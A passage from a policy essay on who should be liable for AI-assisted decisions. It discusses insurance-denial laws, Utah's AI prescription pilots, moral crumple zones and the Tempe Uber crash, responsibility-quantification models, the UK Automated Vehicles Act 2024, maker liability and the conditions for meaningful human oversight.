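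| Texas SB 815 | September 1, 2025 | A company that reviews claims may not let an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | The insurer's medical director individually reviews each denial based on medical necessity, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |

All three laws go further than requiring a signature. Texas restricts the software but not how the reviewer reasons. Its ban is the broadest, but it is hard to apply in borderline cases, because a summary that steers a doctor towards refusal could count as part of the decision. California lists what the reviewer must consider, which in effect requires an individual review. Arizona also requires independent judgement, so it comes closest to forbidding rubber-stamping. But because the law uses the word "solely", a medical director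 could still comply by glancing at the file and agreeing with the software. The difference between a nominal review and a real one matters, because doctors at some insurers have signed denials in seconds.

California and Texas aim their enforcement mainly at companies. In California, a health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime, and its regulator can fine it. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can audit how a review company uses automated systems. The reviewing doctor's personal risk still comes mostly from the medical licence. These laws therefore specify who must decide but add little to that person's risk.

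They also restrict only refusals, so software may still approve a treatment by itself. This makes sense for an insurer, because the patient suffers when the insurer refuses, but the danger with a prescription may be in approving it.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah, by contrast, lets an AI system renew some prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other regulators to set aside state rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement that lets a system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The service, which launched in January 2026, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It is not allowed to start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

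The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how the pilot removes doctors from the decision in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check a random sample.

A doctor's name stays on the prescription throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a safeguard that puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order." But in the signed text, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and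 has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This promise is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's assurance that licensing standards are "untouched."

Patients can still sue, and the FAQ says companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. The waiver is also fair to the doctor, who would otherwise risk their licence over renewals nobody expected them to read. But the professions' argument rests mainly on the threat to the licence, and without that threat the doctor's name gives little assurance that anyone has checked the renewal.

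Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state refused in April, saying the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. But later phases of the pilot would relax that review.

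Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In Doctronic's own analysis, the cases where doctors disagreed with the AI posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It has since raised the requirement for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions overall to 250 in each group of drugs.

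A second pilot, which Nolla Health began in September 2026, goes further by offering first prescriptions for mild acne, limited to creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and that the AI then issues prescriptions itself, with doctors reviewing them afterwards. The state's FAQ describes a stricter start, in which two doctors approve each prescription and the checks loosen only if doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with over 96% of its recommendations.

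A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first and tends to accept it will produce a high agreement rate whether or not the recommendations are good. A better test would have doctors decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, or include some deliberate errors among the recommendations.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services, ABC News reports. But some states are legislating to keep licences with humans, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a summary by the law firm Quarles. Federal law may limit what any state can allow, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

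### When the signer could not redo the work

The Hyatt engineers could have found their mistake. Duncan knew how to calculate the load on a connection, and his firm's procedures called for him to check it. The case supports requiring a signature when the signer can do the work but might not bother. AI raises a different problem when it produces something the signer could not have produced or reconstructed.

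Checking an AI's work is often easier than redoing it. An engineer may be unable to repeat an AI's search through thousands of possible structures, but can still calculate whether the chosen one will stand up. Requiring a signature is very useful here because it gives the engineer a reason to do that calculation. Doctors have fewer such checks. An AI may report a risk of disease from a pattern in a scan that no radiologist can see. The doctor can compare the result with the patient's history, order another test or ask how the tool has performed on similar patients, but none of these shows whether the AI was right about this scan.

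The professions' rules suggest that someone who cannot assess the work should not sign for it. The Missouri commission found Duncan guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the new rods were safe when he either knew that this was false or did not know whether it was true. An engineer who seals a design he cannot assess gives the public much the same assurance. North Carolina likewise allows engineers to take on only work they are competent to do. If signers followed these rules, AI could do only as much as some human could check, which is the limit on delegation that defenders of personal liability hope for.

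Doctors and engineers who sign off on an AI's decision will still miss errors they have no means of seeing. Liability might lead them to ask how well the tool was tested, and on whom, before agreeing to use it. But a hospital or an engineering firm can answer those questions once for everybody, and is better placed to do so than a doctor with a patient waiting. A signature would also give an injured patient someone to sue, though the patient could sue an insured company instead.

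Requiring a doctor's signature can also harm patients. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and that people who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Doctronic has an interest in saying so, but the state took the comparison seriously. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record, it looked at how much information prescribers ordinarily have when they approve a renewal (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). If doctors seldom checked much before approving a routine refill, little may be lost by dropping their approval, and the professions' case for requiring a signature is much weaker there than it is for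 an engineer's drawing of a walkway.

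## The case that named people become scapegoats

Utah has promised not to discipline doctors for AI-issued prescriptions that carry their names. Most people named as responsible for an AI's decisions have no such promise, and critics of personal liability expect them to become scapegoats. The critics also think this will suit the firms and officials who had more power over the system.

### Moral crumple zones

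The best-known name for this complaint comes from *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Elish (2019). A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it, through the way engineers divide the work and the way the press reports accidents.

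One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A blocked pipe led the reactor to shut down automatically, then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission later wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

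The pilots of Air France Flight 447 also had misleading information at a critical moment. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of their Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was right, but each time a pilot did so, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

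US aviation law names the pilot in command as the person directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. That rule has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over much of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Elish argues that if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

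Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Investigators traced them to the software, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians, who could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, had less control than the Air France pilots and took less of the blame. Blame seems to fall most easily on someone who visibly did something, and a signature guarantees that there is such a person.

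Elish studied public blame, not legal liability, so her cases are only indirect evidence about laws that punish a named person. Her notion of "limited control" is also loose, since by her own account the Air France pilots had enough height and time to recover. She notes that automation has made flying much safer, and she does not object to it in itself.

### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. Her job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

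Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, Uber's system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had not set it up to brake by itself or to alert the driver.

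Vasquez could brake or steer at any moment, but she had to notice the danger on her own, in a car that drove itself almost all the time. Footage showed her looking down until just before the impact. Police said that a television show had been streaming on her phone and that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show.

Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In its final report that year, the safety board gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020.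 She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case supports the critics' claim about who gets punished more than their claim about who had control. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. But Uber had chosen to disable automatic emergency braking, provide no alert and rely on one person's attention, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The case also raises doubts about whether liability keeps people attentive, since Vasquez wasn't watching the road even though few workers have a more obvious reason to pay attention than a driver.

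### Oversight as cover

Critics also argue that a rule requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no rule. Ben Green makes this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 such policies. When people worry that an algorithm will make mistakes, treat groups unfairly or apply rules too rigidly, officials ease the worry by promising that a human will check its output. But if the human cannot catch these problems, the algorithm does the same harm under less scrutiny. Green concludes that oversight rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results.

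Utah's assurance that a practitioner is accountable for every AI prescription may give people who accept it less reason to ask how often the system is wrong.

Green's argument depends on people being unable to do the checking. A defender of personal liability could say that overseers fail because they have nothing at stake, and that the threat of losing a licence would change that. As with doctors and engineers, the threat helps only where the reviewer can find the error. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency adopts the system.

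Part of the trouble is that lawmakers often require a "human in the loop" without deciding what role the human should play. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down. The person may also be there so that others have someone to hold liable.

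Someone who corrects errors needs time, information and the skill to use it, while someone who absorbs liability only has to be named and sign off. A firm can therefore easily appoint a person to absorb liability while telling the public that this person corrects errors. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to regulate the human and the machine together as one system, instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

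### Putting a number on "little control"

"Little control" sounds like a matter of opinion, but two engineers have proposed a way to measure it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how well you could predict the final decisions if you knew only what the machine had produced. If you could predict every one, the person added nothing. If the machine's output did not help you at all, the person decided everything. The human share is the uncertainty left in the decision once you know the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty:

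human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends approving half of all claims and denying the rest. A doctor reviews them and departs from the recommendation in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. The final decisions are still evenly split, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once you know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the doctor's share is 0.29.

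| How often the reviewer departs from the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 5% of cases | 0.29 |
| 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| 50% of cases | 1 |

The share is larger than the rate of disagreement because departures are hard to predict, and a few of them create a lot of uncertainty.

How often a sensible reviewer should depart from the machine depends mainly on which of them is better at telling cases apart. Douer and Meyer consider a weapon that identifies targets and an operator who has the final word on whether to fire. The operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from harmless objects, and it is close to zero above three times. In their model, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each shot (roughly an approver, level 4) or need only step in to stop one (roughly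 an observer, level 5). A firm can therefore keep the same person with the same formal powers while that person's share shrinks as the software improves.

### What the measure misses

The formula measures how much influence a person had, not how careful they were. A reviewer who tossed a coin instead of reading the file would have a share of 1. A doctor who checked every claim thoroughly and found the software was always right would have a share of 0, even though she would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

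The measure also leaves out choices that people make before the first case arrives, such as buying the system, deciding how cautious it should be and setting the number of cases per reviewer. A head of claims who did all this but never looked at a claim would have no measured share. This weakens the critics' case only slightly, because a low share for the reviewer often means that other people, and not only the machine, determined the result. But the measure is of little use for judging UK senior managers, who influence results mostly through such choices.

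The share is also an average over many decisions, whereas investigators usually want to know about one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the example of the bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Whether he should have depends partly on how many false warnings such systems produce. For single events, Douer and Meyer propose a further measure of how reasonable the person's action was, which compares its expected value with that of the best action available, given what the person knew at the time. UK regulators ask a similar question about a senior manager's steps, and someone with a tiny share of the outcomes could still fail the test.

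### How others judge the operator

Managers may blame an operator who did what he should have done. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert signals that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. If the operator flushes a full tank, the factory loses about 5,040 shekels on average, and if he walks over to check an empty one, the delay costs 750 shekels. Even when he suspects that an alert is false, the tank is almost certainly empty, so he should always follow the alert, which makes his share of the responsibility zero.

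Douer and colleagues then described an accident to five people who worked there. An operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker largely agreed. The supervisor said the man could have called him. But 30 tanks produce more than 140 alerts a day, each with an expected loss of only about 1.3 shekels, so a call that seems reasonable after the accident would have been harder to justify before it. Five people are too few to prove a general tendency.

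*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with weaker results. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs. One sorted items into sound and defective with the help of an alert system, while the other watched. Each pair used both an accurate system and a poor one. On average, the observers did not assign the sorters more responsibility than the sorters assigned themselves, but they made less allowance for the system's accuracy. With the accurate system, the sorters rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, and the observers rated it at 3.1. Douer and Meyer suspect that a manager watching from further away would be more biased, but they did not test this.

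Research on driving supports the same conclusion, as the title *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* indicates.

Reviewers who fear blame may intervene more, which can lead to worse decisions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave students a similar sorting task. When students who were bad at the task had an accurate system to help them, their best strategy would have given them a 12% share of the decision, but their actual share was 46%. They took on so much of the decision that they would have done better by following the system blindly, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, 40% of the items were defective, so the students had plenty to do. Douer and Meyer expect people to grow complacent where errors are rare, as they are for most signers.

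### The reply: nobody has to sign

Defenders of personal liability answer that the signer accepted the role, could have refused to approve the decision, and earns a salary that reflects the risk. The Missouri court told Jack Gillum, one of the Hyatt engineers, much the same. The philosopher Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion about automated cars. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises his view as being that people should answer for the harm because they set the car's goals, start it and supervise it, even though it may do most of the driving.

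This reply exposes a weakness in the argument from small shares. A lifeguard makes no difference to most swimmers, so by Douer and Meyer's formula the lifeguard's share is close to zero. We would still blame a lifeguard who was asleep while somebody drowned, because the job is to be ready for the rare case, as Vasquez's was.

Douer and Meyer's model also gives defenders some support. A person who weighs errors very differently from the machine's designers should follow the machine less. In one example, the machine is three times as discerning as the human. The human's share is below 10% when the two apply similar standards, but rises to between 40% and 50% when their standards differ more than tenfold. Personal liability could create such a difference, since a wrongful approval may end the signer's career but do almost no harm to the software company. Liability might therefore give signers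 more influence, though decisions may not improve if signers override a machine that is usually right.

### When refusal is a real option

The defenders' reply works only if the signer could have refused in practice, not just formally. Suppose a reviewer has to decide 400 claims in an eight-hour day and must do 15 minutes of paperwork each time they overrule the software. Overruling it on 5% of claims would take five hours and leave 28 seconds for each of the other claims. Overruling it on 1% would take one hour. An employer who sets such a quota has largely decided in advance how often the reviewer will overrule the software, whatever the reviewer's contract says about independent judgement.

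A signer must also be able to tell when to refuse, as the Hyatt engineers could have, because refusing at random would protect no one. This ability may fade. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had relied on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A reviewer who could use a veto well in the first month may be much less able to after a year.

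Outsiders may not distinguish a nominal veto from a usable one. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of actions open to the overseer affected how responsible participants judged that person to be, but the differences between two, four and six actions were not significant. A single "reject" button may therefore be enough to change how responsible a reviewer looks, even if the reviewer has no time to use it.

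Refusal also achieves little if a colleague then approves the claim, and it is only possible for people who can bear the consequences. A senior partner in an engineering firm can turn down a client, and a bank executive can delay a product and negotiate pay that reflects the risk. An hourly worker whose employer counts approvals can neither refuse nor negotiate such pay, and cannot work out how much the risk should add to their pay without knowing how often the system is wrong. The scapegoat argument is therefore much stronger for junior signers than for the executives the UK regime names. It applies to those executives mainly when a supplier can change a model without telling them and they have no practical alternative to using it.

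## The case for putting liability on the firm or the maker

A reviewer with 28 seconds for each claim cannot realistically refuse to sign. The employer who set the quota could lower it, and the company that built the software could make it more accurate. Supporters of holding one of these companies liable argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm and afford to pay for it. Their argument can hold even if the signer is partly to blame, as long as punishing the signer prevents less harm than making a company pay.

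### A £1 million manager and a £500 million fault

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A reviewer can make insurance software safer only by reading more slowly. The insurer can hire more reviewers or stop using the software, and the maker can correct a fault once for every customer.

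An individual also cannot pay for much harm. Suppose a bank manager has £1 million, and a fault in an AI system that she answers for would cost customers £500 million. Another round of testing would cost the bank £200,000 and cut the chance of the fault by one percentage point. It would save customers £5 million on average, so it is well worth doing. But the manager cannot pay more than she owns, so the test reduces her own expected loss by only £10,000. If a ban from the industry would cost her another £2 million in earnings, the figure rises to £30,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) explains why people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

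Managers rarely pay for tests themselves, so personal accountability gives them an erratic incentive as well as a weak one. If delaying a launch for testing would cost a manager a £50,000 bonus, an expected personal loss of £30,000 will not stop her from launching the system. If the delay would cost her nothing, she has a reason to order any test that protects her, even one that costs the bank £1 million and saves customers £50,000. A bank that had to compensate its customers in full would have a reason to compare the cost of each test with the harm it prevents, because it would pay for both.

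Prison works differently, since it does not depend on how much someone owns and nobody else can serve the sentence. But a court needs strong grounds to imprison someone over a mistake, so the threat mainly deters dishonesty and recklessness.

Companies can run out of money too. A start-up with £10 million has little more reason than the manager to worry about the other £490 million of a £500 million loss. The usual remedy is to require the company to have enough capital or insurance before it may operate.

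Choosing between the firm that uses a system and the company that makes it is harder. If fifty banks buy the same lending tool, its maker can test an update once, while the banks would each have to test it themselves. But the maker does not know how many seasonal workers each bank lends to or how many underwriters each employs. Which of them the law holds liable at first would matter little if a bank could pay the maker to take on the risk, but a bank with only a few companies to buy from may not get such terms.

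### The person in the driving seat

The clearest legal example of moving liability to a company is the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act therefore removes the job that the safety driver had in Tempe. The person in the driving seat has less to do than an observer at level 5 of the autonomy scale, who is still supposed to watch.

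The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and frees her from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. She must still be awake, sober, licensed and able to take over, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). She doesn't have to watch the road and may watch the car's built-in screen, but not her phone.

When the car needs her to drive, it must warn her and give her time to prepare. The Act sets no minimum, but the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems is 10 seconds. After the warning period she is responsible for the driving again, whether or not she has taken over. This resembles the rule on autopilot handovers that Elish criticised.

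The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reduces the risk that the handover will leave her unfairly liable. The car must also cope safely if she does not respond, and if it fails to, she keeps her immunity for any resulting offence. She also keeps it if the car hands her a situation in which careful and competent driving could not have avoided the offence. However, section 51 puts the burden of proof on a defendant who relies on the immunity.

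### The company behind the car

Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping it driving safely and legally. If the car runs a red light, that counts as a "traffic infraction", even though there is no driver to prosecute. The regulator can then order the company to prevent a repeat, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Correcting the software can change how every car running it drives, which is more than prosecuting one careless driver can achieve.

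Journeys that need no driver must have a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems on the way. The company behind the software cannot be fined for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's failure. This is one way to divide liability between a maker and a user according to what each controls.

The Act also addresses Shavell's problem by requiring both companies to be of "good financial standing". The Department for Transport wants the company behind the car to have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, and to pay penalties and compensation. The company might show this with cash, an overdraft or insurance.

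Ministers must set a maximum fine but have not yet decided how. The Department for Transport asked whether a fixed limit should be below £10 million, above £25 million or in between. It also considered a share of turnover, and pointed to data protection law, where the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With a fixed limit, a large company's fine could fall far short of the harm, as the manager's would, though losing its authorisation might cost the company much more than the fine.

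### The person who answers for the safety information

Under section 15 of the Act, ministers can still require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government, provided that person consents.

Suppose a company's tests show that its cars brake late for cyclists at dusk, and it leaves this out of the information it has to provide. The company commits an offence under section 24. Under section 26 the nominated individual commits it too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted a burden of proof close to this one for bankers, but Parliament dropped it. The company has a similar defence, but the court ignores it when judging her, so she could in principle be guilty when the company is not.

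If one of the cars then kills a cyclist at dusk, section 25 raises the maximum sentence from five to 14 years. The higher maximum applies to anyone who committed the basic offence, which seems to include the nominated individual.

| Who | What they answer for | Main sections | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | Being fit to drive and taking over when the car asks | 46–48 | The penalties for ordinary driving offences |
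| Authorised self-driving entity | How the car drives itself, and honest safety information | 6, 8, 24, 34–36 | Fines, compensation orders, loss of authorisation |
| Nominated individual | The safety information the company provides | 15, 24–26 | Prison or a fine |
| Senior manager | Consenting to or conniving in the company's offence over information | 24, 25, 27 | Prison or a fine |
| Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to mislead the government | His or her own act | 24, 25 | Prison or a fine |

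In its *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act, the government argues that making one person responsible for disclosures creates a "culture of accountability". Disclosure is a sensible duty to give one person, because someone inside the company can find out whether it has reported its test results, while nobody can promise that a car will never misjudge a cyclist. The company also has an obvious motive to hide bad results, and without them the regulator cannot tell whether it needs to use its other powers.

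The Act takes the opposite approach to crash investigations. Independent inspectors will investigate causes without assigning blame, and the Department for Transport says the regulator that imposes sanctions will not be able to obtain their evidence. People who help explain an accident therefore have less to fear from being candid, though the threat of prison still applies to lying about safety.

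The nominated individual could still become a scapegoat. She depends on engineers to tell her what they found, and section 15 does not require her to be senior, although the Department for Transport expects companies to choose a senior person. The regulations must specify when a nomination ends, so that she does not have to answer for information provided after she leaves.

### What was in force in 2026

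Little of this scheme was operating in 2026. Most of the Act's rules on permits for self-driving taxis and buses took effect on May 15, but in late July much of the rest still depended on further regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government was still consulting on the safety principles it needs before it can authorise any vehicle. It aimed to have the regulations in place from the second half of 2027, Business Car reported.

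London's first commercial service still uses the older arrangement. On September 3, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in cars that drive themselves with a licensed driver at the wheel. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. The driver's position is much closer to that of the safety driver in Tempe than to that of a user-in-charge. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe. There is therefore no British evidence on whether the new division of liability makes companies more careful.

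### A maker that accepts liability

Some makers accept liability without a law requiring it. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness. It decides whether the patient should see a specialist without needing a doctor to interpret the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's output when a clinic uses it as intended. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that makers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses because they are best placed to manage it.

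The arrangement suits a product whose error rate the maker can measure. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, the system detected about 87% of cases of more than mild disease, so the company knew roughly what share of cases the system would miss, and an insurer could price the risk. A primary care doctor's signature would have added little, since few of these doctors are trained to read retinal photographs. The clinic remains responsible for what it controls, such as testing the right patients and making sure those the system flags get an appointment.

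Accepting liability is also good marketing. A clinic that knows nothing about machine learning can reasonably take it as a sign that the maker trusts its product, since a maker that accepted liability for a bad product would lose money.

Makers of general-purpose AI models usually limit their liability. They do not know whether a customer will use the model to plan a holiday or to assess a mortgage, so they cannot estimate how often it will fail or what a failure will cost. A firm that builds a lending tool on such a model can estimate both better, which is a reason to hold that firm, rather than the model's developer, liable for the tool.

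### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may be unable to foresee or control what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

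Putting liability on companies deals with part of this problem, because a company can owe compensation without deserving blame, much as an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Matthias's argument also seems to dismiss makers' responsibility too quickly. Makers may be unable to predict what a machine will do, but they know this and can be held responsible for selling it anyway.

Compensation will not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. John Danaher called this the "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that it could lead to scapegoating. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients need the only ventilator, a doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for life, even with good reasons for the choice. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that guilt.

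This is plausible for choices with no right answer, though some of the burden may pass to whoever writes the machine's rules. It does not apply to most decisions that signers approve. An unaffordable loan or a wrongly denied claim is a mistake, and customers need someone to find out why it happened.

### When fines become a cost of doing business

Defenders of personal liability reply that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. An economist would not object to that in itself. A company that pays for all the harm its product does will stop selling it if the harm costs more than the product earns. If the company still makes a profit, the product may well be worth having.

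The reply is stronger when the harm is a death, which no payment can compensate for, or when regulators miss most faults. If they catch one in five, the company has to pay five times the harm each time it is caught for the threat to deter it. For the £500 million fault, that is £2.5 billion, which would bankrupt many companies.

Companies also act only through people, and those people may not bear the cost. An executive who rushes out an AI system can collect this year's bonus and leave before the shareholders pay the fine. The company could withhold bonuses for several years, but it may not want to penalise someone who is making it money, and it may even indemnify her. A ban or a prison sentence punishes her directly.

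This is a good argument for holding the executive personally liable as well as the company, but not instead of it, because the executive still could not compensate the customers. It also applies only to people who make such decisions, so it gives no reason to punish the reviewer with the quota.

By that standard, the *Automated Vehicles Act* may be too lenient towards executives. Those who decide when to release a self-driving system are liable for the company's offence over safety information only if they consented to it or connived in it. That is hard to prove against someone who never asked what the tests had found. By contrast, a senior manager at a UK bank could have to explain why she had not asked.

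## The case for answerability only with real power to control

On the fourth view of personal liability, a person should answer for an AI-assisted decision only if he or she has the means to control it. An executive who never asked for the test results could have done so, while a reviewer with 28 seconds for each file may have no comparable choice. If a firm can't or won't provide the means of control, it should not put that person's name on the decision, because doing so would mislead the public about who is in control and set the person up for blame.

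The conditional view would also limit delegation, but by requiring real control rather than through fear. A bank whose loan officers have no time to check the AI's decisions could not count their approval as human control. It would have to use the AI for fewer decisions, hire more officers, or admit that the AI decides and have someone more senior answer for that.

### What a person needs in order to control a decision

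*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to avert a risk. An action that would avert it must be available to them (causal power), and they must know that the action is needed (epistemic access), be capable of deciding on it and carrying it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Personal liability mainly affects intentions.

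*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) gives a more practical list of what reviewers need: expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation. A loan officer who approves the decisions of an AI lending tool, for example, needs all five. The paper uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to give people control.

The loan officer must be able to reject a recommendation and to have the tool switched off if it keeps making the same mistake. Otherwise, she can correct the error in her own files, but it will continue in her colleagues' files. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers. A bank creates a pseudo-option if it passes every loan she refuses to someone who will approve it. In *Don't blame me*, participants without a meaningful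 choice felt they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than participants with one.

If a proper check takes 12 minutes, an officer can do 35 in a seven-hour day. A bank with 200 decisions a day needs six officers to check them all, or it can send only the riskiest files to one officer. The second option gives part of the control to the person or system that picks the files. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. An officer cannot fairly answer for a mistake in a file she never received.

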